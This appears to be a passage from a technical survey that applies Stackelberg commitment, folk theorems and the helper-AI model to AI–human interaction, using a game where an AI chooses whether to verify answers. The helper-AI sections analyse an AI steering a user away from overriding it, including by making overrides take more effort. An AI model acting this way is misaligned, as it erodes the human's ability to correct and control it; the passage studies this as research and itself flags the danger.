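Verify and rely is one of several possible outcomes of open-ended play. Skip and check in every round remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. The players could also settle on a pattern in which the AI verifies in odd rounds and skips in even ones, while the human always relies. If either departs from this pattern, they play skip and check in every round afterwards. The human knows that the answers in even rounds are unverified, but she accepts 0 for them because checking would forfeit the 3 she expects in every later odd round. This pattern is an equilibrium if skips are visible and both players have discount factors of at least 1/2. It gives the AI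 an average of 3.5 per round and the human 1.5.

Game theorists call the general results of this kind folk theorems. If the players are patient enough and see each other's actions, almost any outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets more on average than it can guarantee itself. In the checking game, the AI can guarantee itself 2 and the human 1. The AI's average can then be anything between 2 and 11/3, and the human's anything between 1 and 3. The upper limit for the AI is exactly its commitment value. A very patient AI could therefore earn almost as much without commitment, but only if both players expected the equilibrium that suits it best, and the definition of equilibrium gives them no reason to. (The range can narrow if the human is unsure what kind of AI she faces, because the AI then has a reputation to protect.)

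Commitment can benefit a leader by allowing policies that no equilibrium would support and by settling which outcome the players will reach. Letchford, MacDermed and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Optimal Strategies to Commit to in Stochastic Games*, compared these two benefits on randomly generated games, averaging over 1,000 games for each setting. They calculated the leader's payoff from its best commitment, from its favourite equilibrium without commitment, and from an equilibrium chosen by a bargaining rule that favours equal gains. As γ rose, the advantage of commitment over the favourite equilibrium shrank, because threats are more powerful when the future counts for more. The favourite equilibrium's advantage over the bargained one remained large. In a short companion article, *Computing Stackelberg Strategies in Stochastic Games*, they conclude that most of the leader's benefit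 in a typical game comes from choosing the equilibrium.

That choice is a greater risk to the follower as γ rises, because the leader then has more ways to force her onto a path that suits the leader. Random payoffs may not represent real tasks well, but the result suggests that a developer could gain much of the benefit of commitment just by shaping what users expect.

### Commitment when the state changes

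A single decision-maker can solve a planning problem backwards, by finding the best action in each final state, then in the states before those, and so on. This works because later actions don't influence earlier ones. If the AI is committed, its later actions do influence the human's earlier ones, because the human knows them in advance and takes them into account.

Suppose that, before a round of the checking game, the human decides whether to adopt the AI. If she doesn't, she does the work herself and gets 2, while the AI gets 0. (These numbers are again hypothetical.) If the AI works backwards, it starts with the checking game, where its best commitment is to verify with probability 1/3. That gives the human only 1, so she would not adopt it. The AI should instead commit to verifying with probability 2/3. She then gets 2 and adopts it under the strong rule for ties, and the AI earns 10/3.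 Once she has adopted it, the AI could verify less often and she would still rely on it, so its best plan is time-inconsistent.

The best commitment may also depend on how play reached the current state. Suppose half the users have no alternative and get 0 if they don't adopt the AI. Verifying with probability 1/3 is enough to get these users to adopt it. After adoption all users are in the same situation, but the AI earns the most, 3.5 on average, by verifying with probability 2/3 for those who had an alternative and 1/3 for those who had none. A policy that ignores the past must use the same probability for both groups and earns at most 10/3. Memory also allows a committed leader to threaten to keep the follower's payoff as low as possible forever if the follower deviates. Letchford and colleagues point out that commitment makes this threat credible.

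Letchford and colleagues also prove that computing the best commitment in a stochastic game is NP-hard in most versions of the problem. This means it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. If the leader can remember nothing, or only a fixed number of past rounds, the problem is NP-hard whether or not the leader can send the follower signals during play. If the leader has unlimited memory, the problem is NP-hard without signals, but with signals the researchers can approximate the best commitment in polynomial time.

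Their proof for a leader without memory turns a standard logical puzzle into a game. The puzzle is to decide whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. The game starts at a random clause and can move to one of its variables, where the leader's action stands for "true" or "false". The leader can earn the full payoff from a clause only if its commitment at one of those variables satisfies the clause. Because the leader cannot remember which clause it came from, it has to make the same commitment at a variable whichever clause came before, so finding the best commitment solves the puzzle. If the leader has limited memory, adding enough idle rounds before each variable makes it forget the clause.

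For unlimited memory without signals, the proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each item becomes a demand on the follower, with the item's value as the leader's gain and its weight as the follower's loss. The follower enters the game only if her expected losses stay within the limit, so the leader has to find the most profitable set of demands that meets this condition. The adoption example has the same structure with a single demand.

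Signals help because they let the leader share gains without wasting them. In one game that Letchford and colleagues construct, the follower can stop and take 1, or continue to a second state where both players choose between two actions. One matching pair gives the leader 2 and the follower almost nothing, and the other gives the follower 2 and the leader nothing. If the actions don't match, both get nothing. Without signals, the leader gets 0, because any commitment that would earn it more leaves the follower with too little to continue. With signals, the leader can pick one of the two matches at random, with nearly equal probabilities, and tell the follower which one in the second state. The follower then expects slightly more than 1 and continues, and the leader earns almost 1.

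Single-round games are much easier to solve. The linear programs described earlier solve them efficiently when a player can commit. They are also tractable when the players can correlate their actions, according to *Efficiently Solving Turn-Taking Stochastic Games with Extensive-Form Correlation* (Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer, 2023).

### When commitment makes little difference

In zero-sum games, the follower's best response is always the one that hurts the leader most. The leader's best commitment is therefore the policy with the best worst case, which is also an equilibrium strategy.

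*Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin et al., 2011) extends this result to some games in which the players' interests are not strictly opposed. A defender distributes guards among several targets, and an attacker strikes one of them. A target may matter much more to one side than to the other, but guarding the target that the attacker strikes always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. The defender has to choose a strategy without knowing whether the attacker has observed its patrols.

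If a guard who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of that set, every optimal commitment by the defender is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, because both hold the attacker's best payoff as low as possible. The defender can then use its best commitment whether or not the attacker can observe it. Checkpoints at Los Angeles airport meet this condition, but air marshals do not, because they have to fly complete tours rather than single flights. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Korzhyk and colleagues found that the optimal commitment failed to be an equilibrium strategy in fewer than 6% of random games that violated the condition and had a single attack.

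The two solutions often differ if the attacker can strike several targets at once. In one example, an attacker strikes two of three targets and the defender can guard only one. The defender loses 11 if the sensitive target is attacked while unguarded and 10 if it is attacked while guarded. For each of the other targets, the losses are 3 and 0. A committed defender guards the sensitive target two thirds of the time, just often enough that the attacker strikes the other two, and its expected loss is 5. Without commitment, the attacker is certain to strike the sensitive target. Guarding it then reduces the loss by only 1, so the defender moves the guard to the other targets and expects to lose 12.5. Guarding the sensitive target was useful mainly as a deterrent, much as verification in the checking game is useful to the AI only because it leads the human to rely on the AI.

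Commitment also matters less if the AI and the human have the same payoffs and the same beliefs about the world. The pair of policies with the highest shared payoff is then already an equilibrium, since neither player could gain by deviating, but the two still have to coordinate. Suppose each of them can review one of two chapters, and both get 1 if they cover both chapters and 0 if they pick the same one. The two ways to divide the work are equally good, so without a convention they may pick the same chapter. As Garrido-Merchán observes, treating the pair as a single decision-maker gives the right value but does not determine which optimal joint action each of them will select. They can also get stuck in a worse equilibrium. If one division gave each of them 3 and the other gave each of them 1, neither could improve on the worse division by switching alone. An AI that committed to its part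 of the better division would solve both problems.

In Kydland and Prescott's work, the government shares its citizens' goals but still cannot keep to its plans, because each household looks after its own payoff and not the total. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, notes that their result holds even in a society of identical households. A family that builds on the flood plain gets the full protection of the dam but pays only a small part of its cost, so its payoff differs from the government's objective. An AI with a single user can avoid that conflict if the two have the same payoffs. But commitment can matter again if their beliefs differ, because the human may respond in a way that she expects to serve their common goal and the AI expects to harm it.

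## Shared goals and different beliefs: the helper-AI model

In the helper-AI model of Dimitrakakis and colleagues, an AI drives a car for a human who shares its goal but overestimates rare dangers such as accidents. The AI knows both the true risks and what she believes. If it drives as it would for someone well informed, she takes over. It may do better with a slightly worse plan that she won't override.

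### One reward function, two models of the world

A Markov decision process is the standard model of a single agent acting over time. At each step the agent sees the current state, chooses an action and receives a reward. The state and the action fix the probabilities of the next state, and these probabilities make up the transition model. The multi-view decision process of Dimitrakakis and colleagues has two agents who act at the same time. Its main parts are

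- a set of states *s*, and actions *a*₁ for the AI and *a*₂ for the human;
- one reward function ρ(*s*), with values between 0 and 1, which both agents share;
- two transition models, μ₁(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) for the AI and μ₂(*s′* | *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) for the human;
- a discount factor γ.

If the AI follows policy π₁ and the human follows π₂, agent *i* expects the payoff

*u*ᵢ(π₁, π₂) = the average, under μᵢ, of ρ(*s*₁) + γρ(*s*₂) + γ²ρ(*s*₃) + …

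Both agents get the same reward from any sequence of states and disagree only about how likely each sequence is. The AI's model is correct by assumption, so *u*₁ is what both will get on average, and *u*₂ is what the human expects.

The AI commits to the policy π₁ that gives the highest *u*₁ when the human responds with the policy that maximises *u*₂. The human does not revise μ₂ with experience, so the model does not cover a human who learns the true risks.

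### Choosing a lane

A one-step example with made-up numbers shows what the AI can gain. The AI drives in the fast lane or the medium lane. The human either accepts this or overrides the AI and moves the car to the slow lane. A trip is worth 10 in the fast lane and 8 in the medium lane, and an accident subtracts 100. The risk of an accident is 1% in the fast lane and 0.4% in the medium lane, but the human believes both risks are six times as high as they are. The human and the AI agree that overriding is worth 4.5.

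| | True value | Value the human expects |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast lane, human accepts** | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 6 = 4 |
| **Medium lane, human accepts** | 8 − 0.4 = 7.6 | 8 − 2.4 = 5.6 |
| **Human overrides** | 4.5 | 4.5 |

An AI that ignores the human's beliefs chooses the fast lane. She expects 4 from that lane, so she overrides the AI, and the trip is worth 4.5. If the AI commits to the medium lane, she accepts and the trip is worth 7.6.

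The AI can do even better by committing to a random policy if she has to decide whether to let it drive before she can see which lane it takes, for instance at the start of the trip. If the AI takes the fast lane with probability *q*, she expects 5.6 − 1.6*q*, which is at least 4.5 when *q* is at most 0.6875. At *q* = 0.6875, the true value is 7.6 + 1.4 × 0.6875, or about 8.56.

She is then exactly indifferent, so the tie-breaking rule matters again. Dimitrakakis and colleagues use the pessimistic rule and value a policy by the "worst-case" best response. Her best responses all give the same payoff by her own estimate but not by the AI's, which answers a conference reviewer's question about what "worst-case" could mean here. At *q* = 0.6875 she expects 4.5 from either choice, while the true value is 8.56 if she accepts and 4.5 if she overrides. The AI should therefore stay a little below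 the threshold. With *q* = 0.68 she expects 4.512 and accepts, and the true value is about 8.55.

If the AI cannot commit and the two choose at the same time, the human overrides, and every equilibrium gives 4.5. She cannot rely on the AI to take the medium lane, because the fast lane is better for it if she accepts and the lane makes no difference if she overrides. If she sees the lane before deciding, the AI takes the medium lane without any further commitment, because she would override the fast one, and the result is 7.6. A random policy would not help here, because she would override whenever she saw the car in the fast lane.

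The AI gains from allowing for her beliefs only if she multiplies the risks by a factor between 5.5 and 8.75. If the factor were smaller, she would accept the fast lane and her mistake would do no harm. If it were larger, she would override in both the fast and medium lanes.

### Why a shared goal does not remove the conflict

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that any two-player stochastic game, however opposed the players' interests, has an equivalent multi-view decision process that a computer can construct in polynomial time. Differences in belief can therefore produce every kind of conflict that differences in payoff can.

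A one-round version of the checking game shows how this works. The AI and the human both want to reach a good state, worth 1, and avoid a bad state, worth 0. Each player's estimate of the chance of reaching the good state is that player's payoff in the original game divided by 4. For example, if the AI skips verification and the human relies on it, the AI's estimate is 100% and the human's is 0%. If the AI verifies and the human relies on it, both estimates are 75%. The players now share a goal, but their incentives are the same as in the original game, so the AI skips verification and the human checks.

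This is why a random commitment can be best even though both agents want the same thing. If they also shared beliefs, the AI would not need to randomize. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, prove that if both agents use the same transition model and the human responds optimally, the AI can commit to its part of the best joint policy. Her best response to that commitment does at least as well as her part of the policy, so the pair reaches the joint optimum. In the lane example, a human with correct beliefs would accept the fast lane and the trip would be worth 9.

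### What it is worth to know the human's beliefs

Let π̄₁ and π̄₂ be the AI's and the human's parts of the policy that is best according to the AI's model. A naive AI commits to π̄₁ as if the human shared that model. An informed AI commits to π₁\*, the best policy given how she will really respond. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that

value of (π̄₁, π̄₂) ≥ value of committing to π₁\* ≥ value of committing to π̄₁.

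In the lane example, the three values are 9, almost 8.56, and 4.5. The proof is that no human response can give the pair more than the joint optimum, and the informed AI could always have chosen the naive policy.

The second inequality depends on a single commitment and a human who keeps responding in the same way. *When the Correct Model Fails* (2025) proves that in dynamic games where the follower updates her intentions along the way, a leader with an incorrect belief about the follower's best response can have a lower total cost than one with a correct belief. Knowing how a person responds today therefore may not help once her responses start to change.

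The inequalities do not show how large the gains are. To estimate the gains, Dimitrakakis and colleagues define an agent's influence as the most it can change the probabilities of the next state by changing its own action. They measure the change by summing the absolute differences in probability over all possible next states. The AI has an actual influence, calculated with μ₁, and a perceived influence, calculated with μ₂. Suppose the only two next states in the lane example were "accident" and "no accident". Moving from the medium to the fast lane shifts 0.6 percentage points of probability between them, so the actual influence is 0.012. The human believes it shifts 3.6 points, so the perceived influence is 0.072.

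One result limits what the naive AI can lose. Its payoff falls short of the joint optimum by at most

2*d*/(1 − γ)²,

where *d* is the largest difference between the two transition models over all states and actions. A second bound replaces *d* with a measure of how far the human's actual response departs from the one the AI wanted. This is more useful when her beliefs are badly wrong but hardly change what she does.

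Two of the three reviewers of the paper by Dimitrakakis and colleagues for the 2017 NIPS conference could not tell whether such bounds were informative. The first bound usually isn't at the discount factor of 0.95 used in the simulations. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − γ) = 20 in total, while the bound is 800*d*, which exceeds 20 when *d* is above 0.025. If a human believes that an accident risk of 0.1% is 2.5%, *d* is already 0.048, so the bound doesn't rule out the naive AI losing all the available reward.

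Another theorem gives a minimum for what the informed AI can gain. Let π̂₂ be the human's response to the naive policy, and π̂₁ the AI's best reply to π̂₂. If the human would stick to π̂₂ whatever happened, the AI could switch to π̂₁ and gain some amount Δ. She may not stick to it, so the AI mixes the two policies and moves towards π̂₁ only as far as her preference for π̂₂ allows. If Δ is positive, the AI can gain at least

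Δ − γ*D*₁/(1 − γ)² + (δ/2) × *D*₁/*D*₂.

Here δ is the margin by which the human prefers π̂₂ to her next-best policy. *D*₁ and *D*₂ measure the distance between the naive policy and π̂₁, weighted by the AI's actual and perceived influence respectively. Δ cannot exceed the term subtracted from it, so any guaranteed gain must come from the last term. That term is large when she has a clear preference and the AI's change of policy matters more than she thinks.

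The theorem does not cover the lane example. The human responds to the naive policy by overriding, which cancels the AI's choice of lane. The AI would gain nothing by switching lanes while she kept overriding, so Δ is zero. All of the AI's gain comes from getting her to stop overriding, but the theorem applies only to what the AI can gain while her response stays the same.

### Planning over many steps

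For longer interactions, Dimitrakakis and colleagues give an algorithm that works backwards from the last step. At each step it already has the value of every possible next state, both according to the AI's model (*V*₁) and according to the human's (*V*₂). For each state and each pair of actions, it calculates

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₁, *a*₂) = ρ(*s*) + γ × (average of *V*ᵢ(*s′*) under μᵢ).

The values *Q*₁ (the AI's payoffs) and *Q*₂ (the human's payoffs) form the payoff table of a one-round game. The algorithm solves this game with the same linear programs as for a single commitment, then moves one step back.

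In the lane example, the program for accepting maximises 7.6 + 1.4*q* subject to 5.6 − 1.6*q* ≥ 4.5, which gives exactly *q* = 0.6875. Since the programs allow ties, the algorithm can return a policy worth only 4.5 under the pessimistic definition.

A more serious limit is that working backwards ignores how later behaviour affects earlier choices, the same problem that arose when the human could decline to adopt the AI in the checking game. If the driver could take a train that both agents value at 5, the algorithm would still settle on a probability of 0.6875, and she would take the train. If the AI committed in advance to a probability just under 0.375, she would choose the car, with a true value of about 8.12.

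Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that there may be no policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state. In their counterexample, the best policy depends on the states already visited. If the game has no fixed end, their algorithm may not converge to a single policy. Exact planning is NP-hard, so they accept an approximation.

However, the algorithm requires less commitment than the model assumes. Each step's policy is the best one given what follows, so the AI has no reason to abandon its plan when it reaches later steps. It only has to commit one step at a time, before the human acts. This is easier to arrange than committing to a plan for the whole interaction, although the train example shows that it can be worth much less.

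One reviewer also pointed out that the algorithm doesn't guarantee how close its policy is to the best one. Another doubted that backward induction could work in a game with conflicting interests, because such a game may have several equilibria with different values, and the method needs a single value for each state. The AI's role as leader removes most of this difficulty, since the AI picks the outcome that is best for it. Some difficulty remains if two policies are equally good for the AI but not for the human, because the choice between them affects what she does earlier.

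### The simulations

Dimitrakakis and colleagues test the algorithm on what they call intervention games. If the human does anything other than nothing, that action overrides the AI's and incurs a penalty on the shared reward. The penalty represents the effort of intervening. Without it, the human might always take manual control. Any ordinary Markov decision process can be turned into an intervention game.

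They use two simulated tasks, each with 100 steps and a discount factor of 0.95. In the highway task, faster lanes carry a higher risk of an accident, and the human multiplies that risk by a fixed factor. In the food-and-shelter task, an agent on a five-by-five grid looks for food while maintaining a shelter that can collapse. The human overestimates the relevant probabilities and believes diagonal moves go wrong more often than they do. The table lists the policies they compare.

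| Variant | What the AI and the human do |
|---|---|
| **Pure** | The AI knows the human's beliefs and uses no chance |
| **Mixed** | The AI knows the human's beliefs and may randomise |
| **Stationary** | The AI takes the best policy for a single step from the first 25 steps of Pure and repeats it |
| **Naive** | The AI assumes that the human's model is correct |
| **Human** | Both act on the human's mistaken model, as if she had full control at no cost |
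| **Optimal** | Both have the correct model |

Mixed did best apart from Optimal, which serves as a ceiling, but it was only slightly better than Pure and Stationary. All three did considerably better than Naive and Human. Pure and Stationary gave similar results, which suggests that the algorithm usually settled on one policy, although it isn't guaranteed to. The advantage of Mixed was small compared with the lane example, where randomising raises the value from 7.6 to 8.56. A reviewer had asked how a policy without chance could be nearly optimal when mixing may be necessary. The simulations suggest that little was lost by not randomising in these two tasks, but they don't show whether this holds for other tasks.

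When the penalty for overriding was small, Naive did worse than Human. The human kept overriding the naive AI, and so incurred penalties to get a plan that she could have had without them. The lane example has the same pattern. An AI that adopted the human's mistaken beliefs would choose the medium lane and get 7.6. If a developer then corrected only its estimate of the risks, it would choose the fast lane and get 4.5. The Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, where some of this research continued, concludes more generally in its *Research Spotlight* that making one agent more accurate can worsen the joint result unless that agent allows for the other's errors.

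As the penalty for overriding grew, every variant except Human moved closer to the optimum. In the lane example, if an override gave 3.9 instead of 4.5, the human would accept the fast lane. Even the naive AI would then get 9, while an AI with her beliefs would still get 7.6. The results also approached the optimum when the human's errors were small.

The highway results are harder to interpret on this point than the food-and-shelter results. The highway task's cost parameter changes both the cost of overriding and the cost of driving slowly, while the food-and-shelter task varies only the cost of overriding.

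The experiments had no human participants. The simulated human behaves exactly as the algorithm assumes, responding perfectly according to a mistaken model that the AI knows. The simulations can therefore show that the algorithm finds good policies for such a human, but not that real drivers behave this way. One reviewer called the experiments cursory and almost impossible to understand. Another asked for a much larger set, possibly with real-world data. A further objection was that the experiments use a small number of separate states and actions, while a car's position and speed vary continuously. Dimitrakakis and colleagues accept that their algorithm cannot be used in continuous settings and propose gradient-based methods for those settings.

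### Mistaken beliefs or different values

Experiments with people give some support to the idea that a helper should allow for people's misjudgments. In *When Suboptimal Rules*, Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) found that optimal advice did not necessarily improve people's decisions the most. They recommend giving advice that is further from the optimum when the optimal advice is less intuitive. Their experiments involved single decisions, however, and in *Intelligent Advice Provisioning for Repeated Interaction*, Levy and Sarne question whether such methods still work when the same person receives advice repeatedly.

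*When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) also provides evidence about risk. In its example, people choose between $100 for certain and an 80% chance of $130. They tend to take the $100, although the gamble is worth $104 on average. In user studies, a model from behavioural economics that captures such choices predicted people's suboptimal behaviour more accurately than the models of human behaviour that robots commonly use.

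But a person who turns down the gamble may know the odds and simply dislike risk. This matters for the helper-AI model, because the case for steering the human rests on the assumption that she and the AI want the same thing. Suppose the driver in the lane example knows the true risks, but an accident would lower her payoff by 600 instead of 100. She then values the fast lane at 10 − 6 = 4 and the medium lane at 8 − 2.4 = 5.6, exactly as before. An AI that observes only her overrides cannot tell whether she misjudges the risks or minds accidents more.

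The random policy is worth almost 1 more than the medium lane for the driver who misjudges the risk, but 1.1 less for the driver who cares more about accidents, which leaves her no better off than driving in the slow lane. This problem is general because of the equivalence between different beliefs and different payoffs. *Multi-view Sequential Games*, a February 2017 preprint by Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, lists both biases and misaligned reward models as possible sources of the disagreement.

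The AI, rather than the human, could be wrong. If the human's estimates of the risks are correct, the same numbers apply, and steering her from the medium lane to the random policy lowers the true value from 5.6 to about 4.5. Being able to override the AI protects her from anything worse, but less so as overriding takes more effort. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) gives a simple model of this effect for a person who can either accept an AI's answer or solve the problem herself. If solving it takes effort, it can be rational for her to accept the AI's answer even when she knows that her own is more likely to be right. In the simulations, the AI looked good when intervening took a lot of effort, but this was because its model was assumed to be correct.

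An AI that could increase the effort of overriding it could steer the human even more strongly. In the lane example, making the override take slightly more effort would be enough for her to accept the fast lane. MPI-SWS describes later research on shaping a person's environment in this way, including by making some actions require more effort, and notes that in machine-learning terms this is an adversarial attack on the human. Whether it helps or harms her depends on the same assumption about whose estimates are right.

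### What the AI has to know

The AI in this model knows the true transition probabilities, the shared reward function and the human's beliefs. Real systems will have to estimate at least the human's beliefs. In the experiments of Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, a helper could still be useful when its estimate of the human's model was inaccurate. How accurate the estimate must be depends on the AI's policy. Committing to the medium lane works as long as the human multiplies the risks by less than 8.75, but taking the fast lane with probability 0.6875 works only up to a factor of 6. If the AI took the fast lane half the time, the trip would be worth 8.3 and she would accept for any factor up to about 6.4.

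Other researchers study the reverse case, in which the human knows something the AI has to learn. In *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (2023), the human has perfect information about the world and responds optimally to each of the AI's actions, while the AI has to learn about the world. Kleine Büning and colleagues assume that both agents know the transition probabilities but only the human knows the reward. In one of their simulated tasks, the AI unlocks doors in a maze and the human steers a cart towards rewards whose locations the AI does not know. The AI announces a policy at the start of each episode and learns from the human's response. Because a new policy gives her a different maze, her responses to several policies reveal more about the rewards than repeated responses to the same one. After a few episodes, the AI did much better than one that had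 seen her respond only to its initial policy.

If the human usually, but not always, chooses the better action, the AI's part of the best joint policy may no longer be its best commitment, and the best commitment can depend on the starting state. Imperfect responses can therefore cause some of the same difficulties as mistaken beliefs, even when the human and the AI agree about how the world works.

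In all these versions of the model, the human knows the AI's policy before she responds. Dimitrakakis and colleagues close with a list of extensions that includes play without commitment, the case where the "human is learning to respond to the actions of the AI", and estimating the human's model of the world. Two of the four researchers took up part of this in *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019), where the human's policy changes between episodes in a way that the AI does not know in advance. The human's own learning problem stayed open. Kleine Büning and colleagues still list as a natural extension the case where the AI does not reveal its policy and the human only observes its actions.

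## When an AI's policy counts as a commitment

In the helper-AI model, as in every leader-follower model, the human knows the AI's policy and the AI keeps to it. A company that offers an AI to the public can rarely assure its users of both.

### The conditions applied to real systems

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, credit Schelling with two requirements for a useful commitment. The player who makes it must be unable to reverse it, and the other player must learn of it reliably. The policy must also be in place before the other player chooses.

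A developer can fix a language model's policy in advance by freezing its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to an input. A frozen model gives the same probabilities over outputs whenever it receives the same input, so it can carry out a random policy as well as a deterministic one. But its behaviour also depends on the operator's instructions, the tools it can use and the software around it. *A Stackelberg Framework for Resource-Aware LLM Agents* (Wang, 2026) treats the software that controls an AI agent's budget as a Stackelberg leader and the agent as the follower. Wang warns that the framework's assumptions can fail when someone updates the AI model, changes the prompt template or alters a tool's interface.

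Freezing a model can also lock in a policy that has no value as a commitment. Suppose a frozen model works out in every conversation which action best serves its objective. In the checking game it skips verification every time, as an uncommitted AI would. The AI gains from commitment only if its fixed policy includes an action that would not best serve its objective at the moment of choice.

Making a policy impossible to revise is harder. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can replace it at any time, so frozen weights show only that it has not done so yet. The developer cannot change a copy that a user has downloaded and runs on her own computer. A developer can also bind itself to a policy by attaching a penalty to departures from it. In the checking game, the AI gains 1 from each answer it leaves unverified. If outsiders detect one in fifty of these answers, the penalty for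 each detected answer must exceed 50 to outweigh the gain from skipping verification.

A developer can also bind the AI by giving it an objective different from the developer's own. For example, the objective could penalise unverified answers enough that verifying is the AI's best action. The developer could still change the objective later, so the human now has to ask whether the developer is committed.

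The last condition is that the human knows the policy, and freezing the weights does not help meet it. Developers including OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Users can read these to learn what the developer is aiming for, but the model's behaviour depends on how well training achieved that aim, and the developer can revise both the document and the model.

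A model's departures from its specification matter more when the specification requires less verification. If the specification requires the AI to verify every answer and the AI does so 90% of the time, the human gets 2.7 by relying and should still rely. But a developer that wants to stay close to the AI's best commitment might require verification of only 35% of answers. With the same 90% compliance, the AI then verifies 31.5% of them, which is below the threshold of one third, and a human who knows this will check. A developer that sets the requirement barely above the threshold therefore needs almost perfect compliance.

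### Announcement, predictability and habit

If nothing backs up a promise to verify, the human keeps checking as before. The promise can become part of a commitment if breaking it has serious consequences, such as penalties under a contract.

A predictable policy is not necessarily a commitment. In the equilibrium without commitment, the AI always skips verification, and the human checks because she correctly predicts this. Being predictable helps the AI only if she predicts that it will verify.

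Habit is hard to distinguish from commitment. An AI may have verified every answer for a year only because nobody got round to changing its policy. If the human expects the verification to continue, she relies on the next answer just as she would if the AI were committed. But if the developer's incentives change, for instance because computing time becomes scarce, a committed AI keeps verifying, while the developer of an uncommitted AI may switch verification off.

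A human who knows this may still rely. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the developer has already switched verification off, relying is worth 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 to her. If she puts the chance at 70%, relying is worth 0.9 and she checks. Habit can therefore support reliance in the checking game as long as she gives it more than one chance in three of having continued. (How she could estimate that from the AI's past answers is a separate problem.)

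### Bagwell's objection

An irreversible action may still be hard for the other player to see. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, pointed out that models of commitment assume both that one player moves first and that the next player observes that move perfectly. He argued that even slight noise in the observation eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose the AI in the checking game chooses once whether to verify an answer, and the human sees a mark reading "verified" or "skipped" before she decides whether to rely on the answer. If the mark is always right, the AI verifies, the human relies, and each gets 3. Now suppose the mark is wrong 5% of the time, whichever action the AI took.

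Verify and rely is no longer an equilibrium. If the human is certain that the AI verifies, she assumes a "skipped" mark is an error and relies anyway. The AI can then skip without losing her reliance, which raises its payoff from 3 to 4. If she is certain that the AI skips, she assumes a "verified" mark is an error and checks, so the AI has no reason to verify. Skip and check is therefore the only equilibrium in pure strategies, meaning strategies that involve no chance. This holds even if the mark is wrong only once in a million times.

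The objection is counterintuitive because the human ignores an informative mark, even though following it would give the AI an incentive to verify. She ignores it only because, in a pure equilibrium, she already knows what the AI did.

### The reply: an equilibrium with some doubt

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, showed that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. His game also has a mixed equilibrium, which comes close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. The AI skips just often enough that the human has reason to pay attention to the mark.

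In the checking game, suppose the human relies on every answer marked "verified" and on a share *r* of those marked "skipped". If the AI verifies, she relies with probability 0.95 + 0.05*r*. If it skips, she relies with probability 0.05 + 0.95*r*. Since her reliance is worth 2 to the AI,

- verifying gives the AI 1 + 2(0.95 + 0.05*r*) = 2.9 + 0.1*r*;
- skipping gives it 2 + 2(0.05 + 0.95*r*) = 2.1 + 1.9*r*.

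The AI is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which requires *r* = 4/9, or about 0.44. Its payoff is then 2.9 + 0.1 × 4/9, or about 2.94.

The human must also be willing to randomise when she sees "skipped". That requires a probability of one third that the AI did verify. If the AI verifies with probability *p*, Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after an observation, makes the condition

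0.05*p* / [0.05*p* + 0.95(1 − *p*)] = 1/3.

The solution is *p* = 0.95/1.05, or about 0.905. After a "verified" mark, the chance that the AI really verified is above 99%, so the human relies. Neither player can gain by deviating, and the human gets about 2.71 on average.

If the mark is wrong with probability ε, the same calculation gives a verification rate of (1 − ε)/(1 + ε) and an AI payoff of 3 − ε/(1 − 2ε).

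| How often the mark is wrong | AI verifies | Human relies despite a "skipped" mark | AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.0% | 49% | 2.99 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 44% | 2.94 |
| 10% | 81.8% | 37.5% | 2.88 |
| 25% | 60.0% | 0% | 2.50 |

If the mark is wrong more than a quarter of the time, verifying isn't worthwhile for the AI even when the human follows the mark exactly, so this equilibrium disappears. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, finds the same limit by computer for Bagwell's example. The limits match because they depend only on the leader's payoffs, which in Bagwell's example are the AI's payoffs here plus 2.

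Turocy's calculation also gives a third equilibrium, in which the leader rarely commits. In the corresponding equilibrium of the checking game, the AI verifies about 2.6% of the time. The human checks every answer marked "skipped" and relies on 56% of those marked "verified". The AI earns 2.06 and the human earns 1, both much less than in the equilibrium with frequent verification.

Because there are three equilibria, the reply holds only if there is a reason to expect the one near the Stackelberg outcome. Van Damme and Hurkens propose a theory for selecting among equilibria, and Huck and Müller report that it selects that one. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends part of the reply to any number of players. Unless the payoffs contain special coincidences, equilibria with small noise approximate at least one subgame perfect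 outcome of the game without noise.

A remaining weakness is that the human has to rely on exactly four in nine of the answers marked "skipped", although any other share would be just as good for her. That share matters only because it keeps the AI indifferent.

This balancing act can be unnecessary if the AI sometimes fails. Suppose an AI that tries to verify fails to do so 10% of the time. After a "skipped" mark, the chance that it verified is about 32%, just under one third, so the human strictly prefers to check and now has a good reason to follow the mark exactly. The AI earns 2.82 by trying to verify and 2.1 by skipping, so it tries. Verification is again part of an equilibrium in which neither player randomises deliberately. Bagwell's argument assumes the human is certain what the AI did, and a known failure rate removes that certainty.

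### When looking takes effort

Users may also fail to observe a policy because finding out takes time. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy (2013) study followers who can see the leader's action perfectly if they give up a little of their payoff. In many standard games, including Stackelberg's duopoly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the leader's action were invisible. The reasoning resembles Bagwell's, since a follower who is sure what she will see has no reason to give up anything to look.

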